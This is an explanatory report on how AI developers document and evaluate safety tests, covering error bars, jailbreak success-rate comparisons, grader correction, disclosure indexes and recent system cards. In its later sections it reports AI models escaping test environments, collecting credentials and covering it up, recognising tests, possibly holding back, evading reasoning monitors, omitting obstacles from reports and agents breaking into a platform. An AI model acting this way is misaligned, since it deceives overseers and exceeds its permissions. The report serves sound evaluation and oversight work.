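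GPT-4o looked similar to o1 when judged only on knowledge, while o1 looked similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had much less chemistry knowledge, when judged only on refusals. The team classed models as high or low using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it called arbitrary, and used the mild questions only as a stand-in for a test without safeguards. The results are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous these models were, but they show that reporting a second figure can greatly change how models compare.

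Labels such as "without safeguards" also need checking. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused some requests. OpenAI found that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that extra training to stop a model refusing may also damage its skills. A developer should therefore report how many questions the model refused and not assume that the version without safeguards shows the model's full ability.

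### Scores and error bars

For the performance part of STREAM, the developer must report suitable summary figures, usually the average and highest scores, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The developer must also give results under other test conditions or state that it tried none. The highest score matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. In a sample answer, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, which publishing only the average would hide.

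What an error bar should cover depends on the question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in a publication called AI 800-3. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in February 2026, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose that a developer asks q questions r times each. If the questions are a random sample, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is roughly

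B/q + W/(qr),

where B measures how much the questions differ in difficulty and W how much the model's results vary when it meets the same question again. For the fixed set only the second term counts, and more runs can make it as small as one likes. For the wider population the first term remains however often the developer repeats the test. Only more questions can reduce it.

Safety claims nearly always cover more prompts than the ones tested, so a developer that runs each of 50 prompts 100 times and calculates its error bar as if all 5,000 results were independent will make the result look far more certain than it is.

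NIST recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a type of statistical model that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It tried the method on 22 AI models and three public tests, and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than the usual calculations. The method gives correct answers only if it describes the data correctly, so a developer that uses it should also state the method's assumptions.

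### Comparing attack success rates

Two studies need more than error bars to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement. They liken a common mistake to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. To avoid it, researchers need to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, what the attacker knows and can do, and how they combine several tries at the same goal.

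Two models with the same single-try success rate can have very different success rates when tries are combined. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 20% of the time. One always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest, so after 49 tries per prompt an attacker has succeeded on only 20% of prompts. The other has a 20% chance of complying with any prompt on any try, so after 49 tries per prompt the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on all of them.

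Chouldechova and colleagues found a version of this in real models. They reran an experiment that had appeared to show that certain settings for generating text made models easier to attack. Using two of Meta's Llama 2 models, they collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The share of single tries that produced a harmful reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with randomness, because many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from counting the best of many tries.

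The same problem affects claims about sophisticated jailbreaks. One large study gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per prompt but gave its baseline of plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with higher randomness, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that was graded harmful. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored less than 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' advantage over the baseline probably came from repetition.

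Readers can seldom correct for differences in counting rules afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the rule ambiguous in published papers and missing from the accompanying code, and they ran new experiments because the existing data weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A developer that keeps the outcome of every try can recalculate the rate under any rule needed for a later comparison.

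### What the score is compared with

A score of 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge means little unless the reader knows how well people do on the same test. STREAM's part on baselines asks how many people took the test, how the developer recruited them, what qualifications they had, how long they were given and what they could look up. Calling them "experts" is too vague, because even a real expert may be outside their field for part of a test. In one sample answer, microbiologists score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them.

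Weak human baselines can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the human experts were tired, badly paid or short of time, they will score poorly and the model will seem to have overtaken them. Anyone interpreting Grok 4's lead over human experts in virology troubleshooting needs to know the conditions those experts worked under. STREAM gives no credit for details that appear only in the paper that introduced the test, since readers of a system card should not have to search for them.

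A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and provide another comparison. A small company might show that its model scores below a more capable one already on the market. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers judge each model only against the last, successive models can drift to a dangerous level without any single comparison looking bad.

### From the score to a conclusion

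In the last part of STREAM, which covers interpretation, the developer states what it concluded about the risk, how much each test contributed and what other evidence it used. METR did much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it trusted none of its three time horizons, it relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers can therefore see that METR's own measurement contributed little and that some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated.

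The developer must also say what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it gave those conditions to anyone before testing. In the sample answer, the developer has told two government institutes that meeting any three of five conditions would move the model into a higher risk category. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, which limited its choice among the three estimates. A tester without such a rule could pick 11 hours to make a model look safe or 270 hours to make it look impressive.

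Other criteria require the developer to describe any serious disagreement about the decision and to report how long its safety team had to study the results before release, because some companies have allowed only hours or days. The developer must also forecast how much better the model might perform in three to six months as people find new ways to use it. If the developer publishes the weights, the forecast must cover 12 to 24 months, because it usually can't withdraw the model afterward.

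STREAM grades reporting, so a poor test described candidly will score higher than a good one described in little detail. A developer can get full credit without having checked its automated grader, tried other test conditions or recruited a human baseline, if it properly explains each omission. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. The scoring also depends on the developer's honesty.

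The standard does not fully cover attempts to break safeguards or experiments with human users, though most of its questions apply to them. A developer that withholds a hazardous detail must publish a statement from the independent party that saw the detail.

### Who tested the model

STREAM includes relatively little about the testers themselves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask testers to report their expertise and background, how the developer chose and paid them, what access they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. They also want testers to state what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model. These details help a reader judge whether the testers could have found a problem and whether they were free to report it.

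Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, on how fully they disclosed such information. Each report received 0 to 2 points per topic, regardless of how good the evaluation was. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of the evaluators. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, and three described their background.

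METR was more forthcoming about GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed what OpenAI had given it access to, including the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. It opened its post by disclosing that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. Readers should probably give METR's favourable judgement somewhat less weight for that reason, which they could not have known without the disclosure.

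### Tracing a score to its source

A complete record is of limited use if readers cannot connect it to the score that people quote. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results and attaches each to a path with up to five levels: a family of tests, a composite index, an individual test, a section of that test and a scoring rule. In the paper's example, GPT-5 is said to have scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The path shows that this figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced section of one version, MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. For a jailbreak test, the success rates for one try and for ten would have separate paths, which should keep readers from confusing them.

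Alongside the results, the system then shows which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how much of the expected documentation exists, and whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. It also warns when reports of the same test used different set-ups or have results that differ by more than 5%. Researchers and policy readers get separate displays.

STREAM and Audit Cards require someone to fill in a form, and Ghosh and colleagues note that developers have rarely taken up documentation of this kind. Their software instead extracts what it can from existing sources, which makes it practical to cover thousands of models. If a developer never published a method, the software can only show that it is missing, as it did for nearly all the results they examined. The system also misses most decisions made before a test, such as committing to a scoring rule, unless the developer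 documents them elsewhere.

### Official guidance

NIST's guidance on reporting such tests, AI 800-2, appears to still be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial version until March 31, 2026. The draft, which ExecutiveGov described in February, covers choosing a test that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Developers can choose whether to adopt it.

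In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes, including members from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good practice (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's document, NAAIMES (2026), refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2 for more on testing AI agents, so the draft already has some influence. But the draft excludes attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results, and a developer would need guidance on both to document the 99% claim.

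STREAM also leaves experiments with human users largely to future work, but more guidance on them may be coming. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

### The 99% claim with its record

Suppose that a developer claims its model "resists 99% of jailbreak attempts" because it tried 1,000 prompts once each and 10 succeeded. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives the limits

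[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. One success in 100 prompts would also support a headline of 99%, but the upper limit would then be above 5%.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the developer had produced the 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 requests 20 times each, and the results for rewordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the prompts would provide about as much information as 95 independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5). The upper limit would again exceed 5%.

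The record should also state the number of tries per prompt. If each try has a 1% chance of success, ten independent tries would succeed at least once on about 9.6% of prompts. Real tries are seldom independent, so the developer should run all ten and report the results.

The grader also needs checking. Rearranging the earlier formula for grader error gives a true rate of

(m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

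where m is the measured rate and TPR and FPR have the same meanings as before. If the grader misses 30% of successes and raises no false alarms, a measured 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, ten independent tries would succeed on about 13% of prompts. But if the grader also wrongly flags one failed attack in 200, the true one-try rate is only about 0.7%. When successes are rare, even a few false alarms make a large difference.

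False alarms are easy to rule out, since someone only needs to read the ten replies that the grader flagged. Missed successes are harder to find. At a true rate of 1.4%, about four of the other 990 replies would be missed successes, and a random check of 100 of those 990 would find none of them about two-thirds of the time. Testing the grader on replies already known to be harmful, perhaps from the version without safeguards, is more efficient. But if those replies are more blatant than the ones the grader missed, the correction will be too small.

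A full record for the claim might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Members of the public seeking help with chemical or biological weapons through the chat product. Before testing, the developer set 2% as the highest acceptable success rate for one try. One typical prompt attached, redacted. |
| Construction and scoring | 1,000 different requests, each with a jailbreak drawn at random from a large published collection. A success is a reply with at least one usable step. The grader, a named model, recognised 70 of 100 replies known to be harmful. People confirmed all ten replies that it flagged. |
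| Elicitation | The released version with its filters on. With the filters off, 180 of the same 1,000 prompts succeeded. Testers did not adapt the attacks to this model. |
| Performance | One try: 10 of 1,000, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%). Corrected for missed successes: about 1.4% (0.8% to 2.6%, treating the 70% as exact). Ten tries: at least one flagged reply on 60 prompts. |
| Baselines | The previous model, with the same prompts and grader: 40 of 1,000. The same requests without jailbreaks, on the new model: 2 of 1,000. |
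| Interpretation | The best estimate is below the 2% limit, but the interval extends above it. The result does not cover stolen weights or attackers who adapt. The safety team had ten days, and one of its six members opposed release. |
| Who tested | The developer's own staff, with full access. No outside review. |

With this record, the developer could still announce a single figure by saying that known jailbreaks succeeded about 1.4% of the time on the first try, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.6%. It would then have to explain why it released the model when its data could not rule out a rate above its own limit, a question nobody could have raised from "99%" alone.

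## How much developers report today

Real reports usually contain much less than the invented record above. Ghosh and colleagues measured this most broadly by running their Evaluation Cards software on the results a public repository had gathered by June 4, 2026. The collection holds 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests, from 30 organisations. The results come from standard testing software, public leaderboards and direct contributions. The collection over-represents English-language tests and the most advanced models.

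The software first checked whether each combination of model, test and scoring rule came with the few settings needed to rerun the test. Most tests need only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, also need the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and none of the agent tests included the plan or the limits. This is a minimal standard, since a result can meet it without any record of the hardware or the random seed.

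For 180 pairs of model and test, the repository had results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the developers' entries filled in 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries filled in 16.6%. Part of this difference probably comes from how the entries reached the repository. Standard testing software logs its settings automatically, whereas a developer's score may come from a table in an announcement, with the settings published elsewhere or not at all. Ghosh and colleagues argue that any platform drawing on the same sources would have the same gaps. That is fair, but some developers may still have published their settings in a document the repository never included.

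The documentation figure needs more caution. For each test, the software counts how many of 28 fields are filled, such as the test's purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median is 10.7%, or three fields. Many of the fields come from summaries that another program writes from a test's paper and web page, and only 211 of the 635 tests had such a summary. Among the tests reported for GPT-5, the 64 with a summary scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median test therefore has no summary, and its low score may reflect that program's limited coverage as much as what the test's makers wrote.

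Of the 49,865 pairs of model and test, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had scored the same model on the same test by the same rule, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% cut-off. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for example, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. The cut-off does not account for chance variation. In a sample check, the software also identified the test correctly only 77.4% of the time. Some of the differing scores may therefore come from different tests, and some lone results may have a counterpart that the software missed.

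These headline figures cover tests of every kind, including mathematics and coding, so they reflect reporting across the whole field better than they reflect safety testing. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety tests, compared with 15.1% of agent tests and 12.5% of general tests. The low figure for safety tests offers little reassurance, because a repository built largely from leaderboards and standard software will miss most of the private tests behind developers' safety claims, such as xAI's thousands of unpublished jailbreak queries.

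### Two indexes of companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in its 2025 edition was 40 out of 100. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the index as evidence that transparency is declining, and report that the weighted average for the leading developers fell nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. No developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with test questions.

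Overlap between training and test data can distort safety claims in both directions. A model that trained on the prompts in a refusal test will look safer than it is, and one that has seen the answers to a biology test will look more dangerous than it is. The index covers much besides safety, so a company could lose points for keeping its model's design secret even if it documents its safety tests well.

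The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 round, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers relied mainly on public material, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. The last three received failing grades. A poor grade can therefore reflect poor practice, poor disclosure or both.

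### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers far fewer results in much more detail. It applies STREAM to the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time.

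Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, though only one made the first assessment of Gemini. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The analysts had helped write STREAM, so they knew what its criteria meant but were not neutral about the value of those criteria.

Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the reports and found that developers had fully met eight of 23 criteria and partly met another eight. No single test came close to that combined result.

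| What readers got | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met, per test | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 for long-form biorisk questions | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
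| Results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No, but thresholds for individual tests | No |

All three reports are insufficient under STREAM's all-or-nothing rule. A nearly complete report would get the same result as an empty one, so the individual omissions are more informative.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is too favourable to the model. Even so, the expert scores suggest that the modest improvement could be a cause for concern.

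OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real gain in dangerous knowledge. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI concealed nothing. But readers would have needed a warning that scores on the easier version might be close to their ceiling.

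Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. One redacted example would have made this much clearer.

Three reports from one season can't represent the industry today. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. This could be true even though the Transparency Index fell, because a company can write more about its safety tests while disclosing less about how it built the model.

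### Strong scores, reassuring conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized the same reports in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman took the published scores largely at face value and asked why they indicated safety, a question that a full record of each test would not have answered.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, meaning that they had not yet reached that threshold. It gave results from four tests. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain what result would have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that the model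 was weaker than Opus 4. But Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might be dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level challenges, but did not say what success rate would be sufficient. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google had not stated its thresholds either.

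A dangerous model could easily have produced most of these scores, so they are weak evidence of safety, however carefully the companies ran the tests. The companies may have had good reasons for their conclusions, such as that the tests were much easier than making a weapon. But the conclusions would then depend on harder tests or some other argument, which readers needed to see.

AI Lab Watch also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated the score to allow several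 attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that poor elicitation can badly understate a model's ability, but not how often it did. He said companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but better elicitation would require more resources.

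### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Some of these questions no longer apply because developers changed their claims. By autumn 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. A developer that concedes this has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse and its security prevents theft of the model, rather than explain why a high score is harmless. But developers can make claims about safeguards with as little support as claims that a high score is harmless. For example, xAI's card for Grok 4 cites filters without explaining them.

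OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its lower High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has also partly addressed the complaint about vague thresholds. It counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Terms such as "many" still leave room for judgement, but readers can at least ask which condition a test addresses.

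The layout of OpenAI's new card also helps readers see which tests its conclusions depend on. OpenAI now puts the tests it used to assess each threshold in one section and "additional informational assessments" in another. Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic mostly didn't say which tests it based its conclusion on.

OpenAI accepts that its models are High in biology, so readers now need to know why they are not Critical. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level showed slight progress, and the company wrote that it had begun preparing to cross that threshold. thezvi doubted that the models had reached it but was not confident that they hadn't.

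OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day after the card, describes four layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. To check this judgement, readers need to know how well each layer works and whether the layers fail together. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when the failures are independent, but 10% when the same attacks get past both.

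### Claude Mythos Preview

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 the most cooperative case currently observable, which makes it a useful test of how far voluntary disclosure goes. Anthropic published a technical report and a separate risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British security research centre, published their own evaluations.

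*Overview*, an independent summary of the system card, describes the card's alignment assessment as the most extensive in any Anthropic card. Anthropic audited the model's behaviour in 2,300 sessions and found improvements on nearly all of about 30 measures. It also disclosed that earlier versions had broken out of their test environments, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done. The final version did these things far less.

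According to the same summary, the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the audit transcripts. This is a reason to give the improvements less weight, and Anthropic could have left it out by publishing only the improvements. Comparing the model's behaviour in those transcripts with its behaviour in the rest would only partly help, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

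Anthropic nevertheless redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on internal methods to test for dangerous abilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that outsiders still cannot reproduce the claims that matter for safety. They argue for stricter rules, so they had reason to emphasise what was missing, but anyone can see the redactions.

A redaction is better than an omission because readers know that something is missing and roughly where. Anthropic's policy commits the company to keep redactions to a minimum and to give outside reviewers a private version. In one evaluation, the company used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked, so that the evaluation could be repeated. Outsiders can repeat it only if they can obtain the collection.

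### Claims in OpenAI's latest cards

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of test cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes outside the permitted scope. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

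The announcement made the claim in one sentence, without giving the number of cases or whether Astra's safeguards were on. The number matters because, by the rule of three, no failures in 30 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 10%, and none in 300 with about 1%. For the method, readers have to turn to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on what appears to be the same test. In that test, the model encounters a honeypot (a deliberate trap meant to tempt it) while working on hard hacking problems.

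OpenAI added that the card explains how its alignment tests relate to the model's training and how evaluation awareness limits the results. Both affect how to interpret the 0% result. If OpenAI had trained the model on similar situations, the result would be good evidence about those situations but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Outsiders can't repeat this without the tasks, and the comparison depends on the monitor that raises the flags. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, was lower than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half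 as often even if both models misbehaved equally. The actual gap in detection rates may be much smaller, but readers need to know its size before concluding that Astra misbehaved half as often. OpenAI discusses monitorability openly in nearly 30 pages of the card, but the headline figure is not adjusted for it.

The GPT-6.2 card supports its finding on self-improvement with five tests, each of which OpenAI describes in a sentence. The model has to:

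- find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed
- write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- compete against reference solutions to machine-learning contests

Outsiders would need OpenAI's own experiments and hardware to repeat the first two exactly. thezvi thought the five tests were too few to give a full picture but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. thezvi also wanted OpenAI to look harder at why some scores had fallen.

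OpenAI concludes from these tests that Astra meets the High threshold and Sol does not. The claim about Sol needs more support because it is reassuring, whereas the one about Astra is an admission against interest. To check the claim about Sol, readers need its scores, the cut-offs and some evidence that OpenAI elicited its full ability.

On biology, OpenAI's own tests found very little change since GPT-6 Astra, but the outside testers disagreed with them and with one another. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. OpenAI had reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous model, so thezvi's best explanation was that the model sensed it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but the tests may also have measured different skills, which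 would explain the results without deception. Deciding between these explanations would require the test items and the transcripts. OpenAI published the outside results alongside its own, so readers can at least see the disagreement.

OpenAI made other unflattering disclosures about the GPT-6.2 models. The models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had also declined until OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

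Anthropic's recent cards vary from claim to claim in the same way. Readers can estimate the uncertainty in Opus 5's prompt-injection rate from the numbers of attacks and tries, but they can't estimate how uncertain the Fable 5.1 claim is from the statement by itself that Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak.

### Why developers leave things out

Developers don't always explain why they omit something, and their reasons vary when they do. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was Critical in cybersecurity and promised more detail on its testing in the system card at launch. This explains only a delay in disclosure, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept the promise. The card is dated September 3, the day of the launch.

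Mistral, which had failed the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The company argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model, and can build in whatever safety controls their use requires. It also described open models that anyone can scrutinise as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This argument has some merit, since outsiders with the weights can run tests that they can't run on a closed model. But the weights don't include a record of what Mistral tested or found, which its customers would need to know to choose their controls.

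Reed and colleagues suggested several reasons why some items were missing from all three reports they studied, though these are guesses, not the companies' statements. Example questions might reveal hazardous information, but OpenAI had already dealt with this problem in a 2024 study of biological threats by redacting its examples. The questions might also leak into training data, but publishing a single question carries little risk of that. Details of elicitation might help attackers or competitors, in which case an independent party could see the details and vouch for them.

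The remaining item is a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. This is difficult for a company that weighs all its evidence together without a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues accept that such a company may not want to commit in advance. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, and the company could revise this set later. OpenAI already used such indicative thresholds internally.

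None of these reasons applies to more ordinary omissions, such as a temperature setting or the number of questions in a public test. Reed and colleagues think developers could fill some of the gaps by summarising the paper that introduced the test. The expert scores missing from Google's report were one such gap, and Reed and colleagues found them in publicly available papers.

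## How far each kind of safety evaluation can be repeated by others

Outsiders could not repeat every safety evaluation even if developers fully disclosed their methods. Someone with access to a model can often rerun an automated test in days. A trial with human participants takes months, and when a company's staff judge that a model is below a threshold, there may be no procedure to repeat. An exact repeat also requires the model version that the developer tested, which the developer may since have changed or withdrawn.

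### Automated benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software can score. A team that has the tasks, the scoring code, the model version and the settings can reproduce a score, apart from chance variation. Without the settings, the team may get a very different score.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran six models on five benchmarks with generous limits. Each attempt had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), depending on the benchmark. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

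On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the token limit from a typical 64,000 to 5 million added 12 percentage points to the average score. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that people already run with large token budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Allowing more than one answer on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points if the models learned whether they were right, and 9 if they didn't. Two teams could therefore give the same questions to the same model and report scores more than 20 points apart without either making a mistake.

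McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, a medical test, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A small token budget particularly weakens a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because the model may have run out of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, especially recent ones. But without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they could handle.

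If testers record the number of tokens κᵢ that each attempt i had used when it first succeeded, one set of attempts at a large token budget gives a score for every smaller budget. The score at a smaller budget t is the share of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t. Other teams can then compare their own results at whichever of these budgets they can run. This assumes that the model would not have worked differently under a tighter limit.

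### Refusal tests and expert red teaming

To repeat a refusal test, a team needs the prompts, the tested model, the grader and the grader's instructions. The grader is often a commercial model too, so its maker may update or withdraw it. If the grader is updated or replaced, the measured attack success rate can change even though the tested model hasn't.

Keeping the raw replies largely solves this problem, because a second team can then grade them again, by hand or with another model, without access to the tested model. The team can find out how much of the score depends on the grader, but it can't learn from the replies alone whether other attacks would have worked better.

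Regrading with a similar grader may only repeat the original error. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Panfilov and colleagues, who found that advanced models could give dishonest replies that fooled every output-based jailbreak detector they tested. Several teams using such detectors could agree and all be wrong. People who know the subject should therefore do at least some of the regrading.

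In expert red teaming, specialists look for ways to make a model cause harm. This is almost impossible to repeat exactly, because the results depend on the skill and ideas of particular people, and if the same people tried again, they would remember what worked the first time. A developer can still publish the instructions, the hours spent, the access the experts had and what counted as a success.

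A second team working independently is more useful than an exact repeat. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method works for flaws. The estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of flaws they both found. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists, the estimate is 60. The teams have found 30 different flaws, so about half would remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. A developer can run this check without publishing any of the attacks.

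### A trial with laboratory novices

The most direct way to test whether AI helps people do harm is to give a model to some people and not others, then compare their performance on a harmless version of the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, as the largest public trial of this kind in synthetic biology.

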